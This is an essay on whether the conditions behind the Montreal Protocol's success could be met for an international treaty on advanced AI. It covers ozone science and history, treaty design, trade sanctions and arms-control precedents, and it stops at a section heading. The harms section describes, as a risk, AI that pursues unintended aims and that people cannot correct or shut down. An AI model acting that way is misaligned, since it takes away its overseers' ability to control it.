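# Could the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol succeed be met for advanced AI?

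## The ozone treaty in brief, and the basic terms about AI

The Montreal Protocol is a treaty under which states agreed to cut, and later to end, the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it on 16 September 1987. It came into force in 1989, and every country has since joined. People who want an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often cite it as proof that such agreements can work. Its value as a precedent depends on why it worked, and on whether the same conditions hold for AI or states could create them.

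### CFCs and the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 percent of it is in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometers up. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to ground level, it would form a layer only about three millimeters thick. Yet it absorbs most of the sun's UV-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

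Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Thomas Midgley invented them in the late 1920s for Frigidaire, then a division of General Motors, to replace toxic or flammable refrigerants such as ammonia. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Andersen, who co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, describes how their use spread. After refrigeration came pesticide sprays for soldiers in the Second World War, then consumer spray cans, solvents for electronics and aerospace, and foams, and later hospital sterilization and asthma inhalers. Halons, related compounds that contain bromine, were used to put out fires in computer rooms, aircraft engines and military hardware.

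CFCs suited all these uses because they react with almost nothing, and the same property made them dangerous. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂) and then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), which frees the chlorine to react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, according to *20 Questions and Answers*, a guide from the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

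### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the hypothesis in 1974. They had looked for anything that might remove CFCs near the ground, such as rain or reactions with desert sand, and found nothing. Solomon recalls that they predicted a loss of a few percent of the ozone layer over a century. The press ignored the paper for months. It became news because Molina and Rowland presented it at a meeting of the American Chemical Society and the CFC industry attacked them.

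American consumers then began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFC propellants in most of them. Canada, Norway and Sweden also acted early, but most of Europe kept using CFC sprays. The US decision could matter so much because the country accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties.

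Diplomacy took longer. The UN Environment Programme held a conference in 1977 that produced a plan of action, and talks on a treaty opened in 1981. In March 1985 the talks led to the Vienna Convention, whose parties promised to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) notes that the convention did not require parties to use less of any substance.

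Two months after Vienna, in May 1985, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported what became known as the ozone hole. The Survey had measured ozone over Antarctica since the 1950s, and its springtime readings had fallen by more than 30 percent. Nobody had predicted this. Solomon remembers scientists at meetings who assumed the British group was wrong, until other Antarctic stations and satellite data confirmed the readings.

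The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. Its original terms, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, were modest compared with its later reputation. Each party had to cap its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, at 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and at 50 percent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, and parallel limits covered production. The protocol only froze halons at the 1986 level, starting in 1992. Producers could exceed their limits by 10 or 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries, which had more time to comply.

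The text also contained a way to tighten itself. After a review of the science, the parties could adjust the cuts by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represented at least half of their total consumption, and the result bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new substance needed an amendment. The parties have used both routes many times:

- In London in 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phase-out of CFCs and the other most damaging substances, by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.
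- In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the developed countries' deadline for CFCs up to 1996. They also began to control the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had brought in as less harmful replacements.
- In Kigali in 2016 they added 18 hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the next generation of replacements. HFCs do no damage to ozone, but many of them warm the climate strongly, and this was the first time the parties had controlled anything for the climate's sake alone.

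Most of the protocol's effect came from these revisions. In the Ozone Secretariat's projections, the 1987 terms and even the London terms would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere. The amount starts to fall only under the Copenhagen terms. So anyone who cites "Montreal" as a model is citing some thirty years of bargaining that started with the 1987 text.

### What the treaty achieved

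In 2009 the Protocol became the first environmental treaty that every state had ratified. It now has 198 parties and controls nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection*, the parties have phased out 99 percent of these substances, or roughly 1.8 million tonnes weighted by ozone-depletion potential (ODP). ODP is the ozone loss that a kilogram of a substance causes relative to a kilogram of CFC-11, one of the main CFCs. In November 2026 the Secretariat updated the phase-out figure to 99.5 percent. Most of what remains is HCFCs.

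That percentage describes the production and use that states have ended, and the atmosphere lags far behind. Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by less, almost 80 percent between 1987 and 2022, partly because old refrigerators and foams still leak. In 2022, the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by its power to destroy ozone, was only 18 percent below its peak. Negotiators also exempted chemicals that factories make only as raw material for other products, assuming that about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, treat that exemption as a reason why the ozone layer is healing more slowly than it could.

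The ozone layer is healing, with full recovery over Antarctica expected around 2066. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, although the hole's size varies from year to year with the weather. The damage the treaty prevented is probably a better measure of its success. If emissions had kept growing by 3 percent a year after 1987, the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere would have reached nearly ten times their 1980 level by the mid-2050s, and harmful UV-B at the ground would have roughly doubled.

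### The basic terms about AI

The AI models discussed here are very large mathematical functions. A model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training rather than by hand. In the main phase of training, the developer's computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the computers slightly adjust every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate, program and reason. Further training rewards it for good answers and for finishing tasks. Running the model means using it after training, with the weights fixed.

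Both activities need compute, the computing power that specialized chips in data centers supply. Engineers count training compute in operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the main phase is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running it takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, would take around 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, some thirty billion times fewer. This difference matters for any treaty because training a leading model is a large industrial project, while running a finished one takes little enough computation to be done in many places at once. If a rule applies only above a certain amount of training compute, regulators call that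 amount a compute threshold.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that build them. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Some developers keep their models' parameters, or weights, secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot delete the copies people have downloaded, and users with modest resources can often train away the models' safeguards.

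Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, but several leading companies are working toward it or expect it. Some proposed treaties would forbid it without restricting today's models.

### The harms a treaty would aim at

CFCs caused one harm through one mechanism, and a kilogram did the same damage no matter who released it. Proposals for an AI treaty address at least three different harms.

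Misuse is the AI risk most like ordinary crime and terrorism. A person or group uses a capable model to do something harmful that they previously lacked the skill to do, such as making a dangerous pathogen or breaking into the systems that run a power grid. The model works as its user intends, so the harm comes from the user's aims.

Loss of human control means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and people cannot correct it or shut it down. This may happen even if the user has done nothing wrong. Training shapes a model's behavior without giving anyone a readable list of its goals, so a developer can be wrong about what it has built. Such an error could do more harm in a more capable system, which is why this worry matters most in arguments about superintelligence.

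AI could lead to war in more than one way. If armies hand targeting or battlefield decisions to AI, a crisis may escalate faster than their leaders can follow. Even if no one has used AI as a weapon, a state might attack a rival because it expects the rival's AI to bring a lasting military advantage and thinks time is running out to prevent it.

A rule that helps with one of these risks may do little for another. For instance, keeping weights secret makes misuse harder but does nothing to stop a developer from losing control of its own system, and it might make a rival state more nervous. The effect of an AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on what exactly it restricts.

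### The conditions to examine

The Ozone Secretariat's *WOD2026* (2026) credits the Protocol's results to policy that followed the science, universal participation, strong compliance, dedicated funding and effective partnerships. Most of these are things that states did once they had decided to cooperate, and they leave open why cooperation was within reach. Sunstein looks for the answer in national self-interest, above all in what the United States stood to gain even if it acted alone. Other explanations start from the chemicals, the industry that made them or the state of the science. Taken together, they give eight conditions to test against AI:

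- a controlled item that a treaty can define exactly
- a small number of producers
- safe substitutes
- physical signals that others can check
- scientific agreement on the harm
- time to act, and a chance to undo damage
- a moderate cost of restraint, with a gain even for a state that acts alone
- little military or strategic value

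## What people mean by a Montreal Protocol for AI

People who call for a Montreal Protocol for AI may be making any of three claims. The most modest is that global restraint is possible, because states once gave up a profitable technology everywhere. A bolder claim is that AI shares the features that made the ozone problem manageable, such as the small number of producers. The third is that negotiators should copy the treaty's timetables, expert panels, trade rules and procedure for revision. Advocates often switch between these claims without saying so, although evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

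### Global restraint is possible

Before 1987, many economists believed that states could not solve a problem like ozone depletion together, according to Jehn's (2026) history of the Protocol. Each country would do best if the others stopped making CFCs while it kept making them, because it would then have both the chemicals and a mostly intact ozone layer.

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, sees the same trap in AI, where companies and countries fear they will lose if they slow down and others don't. In September 2025 Harris and Aza Raskin interviewed the ozone scientist Susan Solomon for *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the Center's podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. They said they hoped the episode "debunks the spell we're under of inevitability". They argue that believing the race can't be stopped helps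 make it so, because a company or government that believes this never looks for another path. The Center's newsletter that month, *From Ozone to AI*, also described inevitability as a spell that can be broken.

Their proposal is fairly loose. In the episode they imagine governments overseeing their own AI companies, agreeing on standards and sharing information about risks. They also suggest that China might move first by banning uncontrollable AI at home, which could make it safer for others to follow. In March 2026 Harris said on the podcast *The Great Simplification* that countries should set "clear red lines" against losing control of AI instead of running an arms race.

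Most countries joined the Montreal Protocol over the two decades after 1987, but the Center for Humane Technology's page for the episode says representatives of "all 198 UN member nations" came to Montreal that year to sign. The actual history arguably supports Harris's case better, because it shows that a treaty can start with a couple of dozen states.

Several campaigns active in 2026 cite the Montreal Protocol in a similar way. PauseAI, which wants a treaty to pause the development of the most powerful models, lists the Protocol first among eight precedents in *The Feasibility of a Pause*. It credits the Protocol with cutting emissions of ozone-depleting substances by more than 99 percent, but production and use fell by roughly that much, and emissions have fallen by less.

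The French Center for AI Safety and two partner organizations launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what no one may do with AI or build into it. It doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and developing systems that people cannot shut down. It cites the Protocol, along with the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, as evidence that such an agreement is "entirely achievable".

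There is also a small Canadian petition, *The Godfathers of AI, on the record*, whose organizers want Canada to convene an emergency summit on AI. They note that Canada hosted the Montreal talks and say it stepped in when the biggest powers could not. The second claim is doubtful, because the United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, and Solomon remembers the country as influential in the negotiations.

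The most careful version comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work toward superintelligence. In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a draft treaty that would ban large training runs and restrict AI research. He listed the Protocol as a precedent, after the US–Soviet arms agreements, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the bans on biological and chemical weapons. He cited these cases only to show that his proposals are "not totally unprecedented", and warned his audience not to take them as a sign that the job would be easy or normal.

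The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can hold back a profitable technology across the world, but this answers only people who think such treaties cannot exist. People who call the AI race inevitable usually mean that the United States and China, or a handful of companies, won't stop, given what each expects to win. One success from the 1980s is weak evidence against that view. So is a list of successes, because it leaves out the failures and so doesn't show how often attempts fail. PauseAI answers people who think AI looks more like the failures by saying that "everything that ever happened had a first time". That's true, but it would be equally true if the Montreal Protocol had collapsed.

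In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) grants that Montreal shows swift action is sometimes possible, but notes that action on climate change is still difficult even though the scientific consensus is fairly clear. AI, in his view, moves fast and has "no consensus and even less willingness to act in a coordinated manner". The essay reviews a 600-page book on global AI governance in which Chesterman found the word "we" more than 400 times. He objects that explaining why "we" need global rules does not explain why the states and companies that hold the power would create them. The same objection applies to the story of humanity rallying to save the ozone layer, because it was particular governments that acted, for their own reasons.

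Governments' willingness was mixed in the autumn of 2026. In *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response to that September's UN General Assembly, Aguirre (2026) reports that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. In the same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) write that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

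### AI resembles the ozone problem

Alex Baxter's 2026 essay on AI governance contains the most direct comparison. Baxter argues that governments in the 1980s could monitor the problem because they could measure CFC production, and that today's equivalent is "the concentrated supply chain of high-end computational power". AI models are opaque, but the chips that train them are physical, expensive, hard to make and produced in few places. A treaty modeled on Montreal would therefore place "a verifiable ceiling on the scale of training runs". Baxter concedes that states could hide computing clusters or refuse to take part.

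The comparison works better for production than for harm. Chemistry fixed how much damage a kilogram of any one CFC could do, so a cap on kilograms was also a cap on damage. Compute is only one ingredient in a model, and the same number of operations might train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of operations that a given ability requires. Baxter's version therefore depends on compute remaining a good proxy for danger for as long as the treaty lasts.

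An older paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposes giving a single international institution a monopoly on developing advanced AI. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can do most of what people can do.) Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on training compute, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations. Training the 100-billion-parameter model described in the previous section would exceed that limit, since it takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

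In their plan, the United States and a small group of other countries would impose national moratoria, which would then become the foundation for a treaty. Action on ozone followed roughly this order, as a few countries restricted CFC sprays years before the Montreal Protocol. But they cite ozone mainly for the world's move "from CFCs to the safer HFC technology". The plan's consortium would have to supply the equivalent, AI whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits.

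So this reading needs a substitute that exists or is at least within reach. Hausenloy and his co-authors admit that they "lack substantial empirical evidence supporting safer architectures", and they don't address political feasibility. Their precedent is also less tidy than they suggest, since the parties to the Protocol had to amend it in 2016 to restrict HFCs too. The Protocol also left production with the existing chemical companies and reduced what they were allowed to make, rather than concentrating production in one institution.

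On 16 September 2024, the Montreal Protocol's 37th anniversary, Tom Dlal posted a short note on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, calling the treaty "one of the greatest examples of international cooperation to date". A commenter objected that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" because the industry was heavily concentrated, it had very few plants, and the chemicals were very easy to replace. The commenter therefore thought people were wrong to take hope from the treaty for climate change, biosecurity or AI.

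The response was that ozone had still required a joint decision, and that AI is concentrated too. Only a handful of labs, all in one country, had frontier models, so it would be fairly easy to pause them "for a little while at least". The thread also contains a more modest defense, that successes are worth studying even where there are few parallels, because people underrate what political will can do. This defense relies only on restraint being possible, and no longer on AI resembling ozone.

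The response addresses only part of the objection that AI doesn't resemble the ozone case. It shows that the AI industry is concentrated, as the CFC industry was, but offers no parallel to the easy substitution of other chemicals for CFCs. It is also dated, because by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, so a pause in one country would achieve less than it would have in 2024. A temporary pause is also much less than the ozone treaty required of its parties, who had to give up CFCs permanently.

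The ozone problem may also look easier in hindsight than it did to anyone planning for it in 1987. Solomon calls it an "urban myth" that the chemical companies already had replacements ready, although she thinks it helped that other options existed. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout*, which defends the Protocol as a model for climate policy, traces the "allegedly easy" verdict mostly to the belief that alternatives were known and available beforehand. It says the treaty pushed industry toward goals it could not at first meet, with temporary exemptions for essential uses that had no alternative. The transition went so smoothly that hardly anyone outside the field noticed. Still, the commenter was right about the industry. Solomon says that perhaps a dozen companies made CFCs, and that they did not earn enough from them to justify a long fight.

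She is much less sure about AI. When the hosts of *Your Undivided Attention* drew the parallel for her, she answered that "there may be a big difference". The American public cared about ozone, could do something simple about it, and stopped buying spray cans. She says such problems must be personal, perceptible and practical, and she doubts that most people understand AI well enough to demand a change. AI companies are also in a different position, because they are looking at "the enormous amounts of money that they see available to be made".

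Scher agrees that much more money is at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. He puts the CFC market at around $10 billion at the time of the treaty, while the chip designer Nvidia alone had a stock value of $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but his rough guess is that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger. He adds that the world does not yet see AI as dangerous in the way it sees chemical or nuclear weapons. However, he argues that one difference favors a treaty, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that believed this would have a reason to stop even if it cared only about its own survival.

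Neither the ozone scientist nor the person who proposed a treaty is willing to say that AI is like ozone. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to share, at the same time, enough of the features that led governments to act in the 1980s. Having few producers would not be enough, because that makes a ban feasible but does not make any government want one.

### The treaty's machinery is worth copying

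The ozone negotiators first agreed on a general treaty, the Vienna Convention, and left the difficult parts for later. The convention did oblige states to work on future protocols to reduce emissions, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* points out. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, proposes the same approach for AI. States would quickly adopt a convention on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about it. Separate protocols would then address the most urgent issues, including public safety and security.

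Harris and Raskin also like this feature, which they call a "skeleton framework". Solomon told them that it was filled in as international groups of experts reported to the parties on the science, replacement technologies, impacts and costs, while engineers from different companies began discussing what they could do. The 1987 text already scheduled a 50 percent cut in production, so she understates the first protocol when she describes it as little more than a freeze, but she is right that the early demands were mild.

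Her best evidence for the framework is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs. Few members of the public knew about it, and she expected that the US Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority, would never approve it. The Senate approved it in 2022 because industry and environmental groups both wanted it. Once the structure was in place, a further step could succeed without a public outcry.

Josephine Schwab, who writes about what AI governance can learn from climate policy, gave more specific advice in a 2026 forum comment. Schwab has three suggestions:

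- "Establish capability thresholds as deployment gates." A developer could not release a model that passed a set level on tests of dangerous abilities until it met legally binding conditions. The evaluations that the research organization METR runs before models are released could be a starting point.
- Make it costly to leave. The Protocol had trade measures against countries outside it, whereas any state could walk away from the Paris climate agreement for free. An AI treaty might tie membership to market access or legal liability.
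- Take proposals through political channels that climate groups and others have spent decades building, because trust and access to parliaments are slow to acquire.

The suggestion about leaving draws the most on the Protocol itself, while the thresholds have less precedent there. Schwab argues that the treaty worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators, but the 1987 limits took effect on fixed dates, not when an indicator reached a certain level. The parties then tightened the limits after reviewing the science. A restriction triggered by a model passing a test would be new. Schwab acknowledges that such tests are hard to set while the technology is developing so fast.

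Anyone who wants to copy the design of the ozone treaties for AI has to show that the design contributed to their success, and climate policy makes that harder to show. As Solomon notes, the UN climate convention also began as an agreement to keep talking and to cut emissions later, and it has not produced anything like the phase-out of CFCs. A framework gives governments a forum in which to act once they are willing, and may make them a little more willing over time. Ozone depletion was also slow enough that the parties had time to revise their treaty in 1990 and again in 1992. An AI agreement on that schedule could be several generations of models out of date before its first revision.

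Trade measures hurt a country outside the treaty only if the members control something it needs and can't easily get elsewhere. Advanced chips might meet this condition for AI, as long as the countries that make them are in the treaty and an excluded country can't make its own.

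## What counts as a success condition, and whether a treaty can create one

The EA Forum commenter who called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" was relying on an argument that many skeptics share. Written out, it runs:

1. The Montreal Protocol succeeded because certain conditions held, such as a concentrated industry and replaceable chemicals.
2. Those conditions do not hold for AI.
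3. So an ozone-style treaty on AI would fail.

Debates about AI treaties mostly concern the second premise, that AI lacks the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol succeed. The first premise, that those conditions made the Protocol succeed, is ambiguous. If it means that the conditions were enough for a treaty to succeed, it doesn't follow that an AI treaty would fail without them. A drought is enough to ruin a harvest, but harvests also fail in wet years. The conclusion follows only if the Protocol would have failed without those conditions. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that negotiators cannot create a missing condition.

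A success condition is any feature of a problem or its setting that makes an effective agreement more likely. Some conditions may be necessary. Others only help, so a treaty can lack one of them and still work if it is strong in other ways. A condition may exist before negotiations begin, or the treaty may create it.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes both conditions that already existed and conditions that were created. The negotiators were lucky that the chemicals were specific and man-made, with fairly limited uses, and that the scientific doubts were easier to resolve than usual. But DeSombre agrees with Solomon that substitutes were not ready in 1987, and *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* offers evidence that the treaty's limits prompted much of the research on substitutes.

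A condition can also exist before a treaty and persist partly because of it. The CFC industry was already concentrated in 1987, and the parties took steps to keep it that way. They discouraged exports of CFC-making technology to countries outside the treaty. They also allowed extra output to supply developing countries, so that nobody would need to build new plants there, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

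### One success and several explanations

A single success can't show which conditions were necessary, because any features that made no difference were present too. To test whether a feature was necessary, you would want a similar case that lacked only that feature. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and the Protocol shows the outcome of only one. Climate change is the usual comparison, but it differs from ozone in many respects, so writers can attribute the different outcomes to whichever difference they find most important.

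Sunstein stresses that the United States stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol's controls even if it acted alone. He contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which prominent estimates suggested the country would lose by joining. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. On this account, ozone was never a prisoner's dilemma for the United States.

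Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, disputes Sunstein's account of Kyoto. Magraw was a US official for most of the 1990s and recalls that cost-benefit analysis did not play a strong role in climate policy. Agencies with different mandates bargained with one another, and Congress was hostile to regulation of any kind. Magraw also thinks Sunstein underrates how much more uncertain the climate problem was, and how many more activities contributed to it. Sunstein could still be right about Montreal, but the contrast with Kyoto becomes weaker evidence for that view.

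National interest may not be fixed either. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that governments weigh domestic costs and benefits, but argue that the usual estimates of climate damage leave out most of the reason to act, which is to insure against a catastrophe of unknown probability. A government that came to see emission cuts as insurance could change its mind about a treaty. Scher's argument for halting work on superintelligence because it might kill its own builders relies on a similar change of view.

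In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) gives commerce more weight than scientific agreement in explaining the Montreal Protocol. After the US banned most CFC sprays, American producers complained that their European competitors had an unfair advantage. From 1986 the American producers supported international controls, while the Europeans kept resisting and cited the scientific uncertainty. Grundmann rejects the common story that scientists agreed and governments then acted. The report that established a worldwide decline in ozone came out in 1988, a year after the Protocol was signed, and in Grundmann's reading it still offered no consensus on the cause.

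Yet *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists strong scientific consensus among the features that made the ozone problem manageable. So there is disagreement about whether this supposed condition even held in 1987, apart from whether it was necessary.

The policy scholar Edward Parson gives technical assessment the central role in the protocol's success. At their first meeting, in Helsinki in 1989, the parties endorsed the expert panels, and they used the panels' reports to decide which further cuts were needed and feasible. Solomon credits these panels with filling in the treaty's framework. The panels included people from the industries that used the chemicals. According to DeSombre, oil and gas representatives who had served on panels about halons changed how their companies fought fires, and the rest of the industry eventually followed.

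These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they account for different stages of the protocol's history. American self-interest and the producers' wish for equal treatment help explain why there was a treaty in 1987. The panels began work too late to explain the signing, but they can help explain how a 50 percent cut became a phase-out. None of these explanations shows why a country with a growing CFC industry and little concern about ozone would join.

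### How trade bans changed the incentive to join

The economist Scott Barrett has concentrated on that problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. The ozone treaty tried to enforce participation through Article 4, which restricted trade with non-members unless they could show that they were meeting the limits anyway. As the OECD describes it, the article applied to more and more goods over time:

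- **The chemicals themselves.** Members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members from 1990, or export to them from 1993.
- **Products containing them.** A list that took effect in May 1992 covered refrigerators, vehicle air conditioners, aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and some kinds of insulation. Members that did not object had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-members.
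- **Products made with them.** The treaty told members to consider a similar ban on goods that contained no CFCs but whose makers had used them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents.

A simplified version of the model in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) shows why such rules can matter. Suppose there are N identical countries, and each gains v from trade with each of the others. Giving up the chemicals costs a country c, net of the benefit it gets from its own restraint. It also benefits when others give them up, whether or not it joins the treaty.

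Without trade rules, joining simply costs c, so no country joins, although all of them would be better off if everyone did. That is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have joined, a country gets vk − c by joining and v(N − 1 − k) by staying out. Joining is better when

k > (N − 1)/2 + c/(2v).

If there are 21 countries and joining costs each one as much as its trade with four partners is worth, the threshold is 12. A country does better to join if more than 12 others are in, and to stay out if fewer are. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each country prefers restraint if it is confident that the others will also show restraint. Everyone joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes, so the difficulty is getting enough countries to join together to pass the threshold.

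By the same formula, trade rules can't help if giving up the chemicals costs a country as much as its trade with all 20 partners is worth. No number of members would then make joining worthwhile, and the countries would still be in a prisoner's dilemma. For AI, a government that expected a decisive advantage from staying out might well value that advantage as highly as its trade with every partner.

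Barrett and Dannenberg also tested the idea in a laboratory, where groups of players voted on whether to make trade depend on contributing to a common good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if a minimum number of players voted for it. Groups tried the link less often under the second rule, but they were more likely to cooperate when they did, and they did better overall.

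The Protocol resembled the more successful version because it set a minimum level of participation. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* points out that only 46 countries ratified it initially, but they included all the major producers, among them the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite Wagner's finding that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restrictions.

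South Korea is the clearest case. It produced 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates put its cost of adapting far above any aid it could expect. But the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. South Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

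In 1993 the treaty's technical experts reported that no test could detect whether a manufacturer had used CFC solvents on electronics. The parties couldn't have enforced a ban on such goods, so they dropped the idea. Korea had joined a year earlier, when a ban on its electronics still seemed possible. The OECD lists other reasons Korea had for joining, including technical cooperation and a ten-year grace period, and considers it impossible to separate their effects.

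Bringing in China and India took money as well as trade bans. Both could make CFCs themselves, and DeSombre notes that countries like these might have formed a trading bloc outside the treaty, which would have made staying out more attractive to others. Forecasters at the time expected the two countries to account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008. Both made it clear that they would join only in return for money. At the London meeting in 1990, the parties agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined soon afterwards and India in 1992. Once both had joined, so few countries remained outside the treaty to trade with that almost all of them had reason to join too.

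The fund also gave developing countries a new, perverse incentive to increase production, which they could legally do during their grace period, because richer countries would later pay them to stop. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's executive committee turned down requests like this and ruled out support for newly built plants.

An AI treaty that copied the Montreal Protocol's trade bans would also risk retaliation. Barrett warned in 2008 that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, threshold effects are harder to achieve once outsiders can impose their own tariffs, and a promise not to retaliate isn't believable. A ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside an AI treaty would be most dangerous to use against a major power, which is also the kind of outsider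 that would matter most.

### Restraint without the ozone conditions

If a condition is necessary, every case of successful restraint must meet it, so cases outside environmental policy are a useful test. *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas's essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, collects technologies that states delayed, abandoned or never built, often when people at the time thought their development was inevitable. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out.

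Like PauseAI's list of precedents, this one leaves out the failures. Maas also sees a bias in the other direction, because people remember the dangerous weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't. Both biases are probably real, and nobody knows which is larger, so the list can't be used to estimate the odds for AI.

Many entries are also poor examples of restraint. By Maas's own account, some projects ended because the technology looked unworkable, cost too much or duplicated something else, and others ended because of political infighting. Treaty commitments, public pressure or worry about the risks seem to have been decisive in only a few cases.

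But selection is a problem only for estimating how often restraint works. One real success without a given condition shows that the condition isn't necessary, however many failures there are. CFCs had little military value, but arms control provides examples of restraint on technologies that had a lot. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, review the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow agreed to cut the most powerful weapons they had. Each side could inspect the other's bases, watch them by satellite and, under the first treaty, station inspectors around the clock at certain facilities. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 members, bans a whole class of weapons and also provides for inspections.

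These examples have limits. START left both countries heavily armed, while the ozone treaty eventually required a phase-out. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, and Syria used chemical weapons despite the convention. Still, the examples show that states sometimes limit things of great military value if they can check on one another.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program until defectors exposed it. The arms control cases suggest that some conditions can make up for others. A treaty might survive weak checks when little military value is at stake, but it probably needs strong ones when a lot is.

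Maas doesn't think these precedents make restraint on AI easy. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and brought in no money along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas found that these features, and many of the features that had made coordinated bans possible, were weak or absent in AI. AI's commercial success since 2022 has strengthened the point about money.

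### When a missing condition is a barrier

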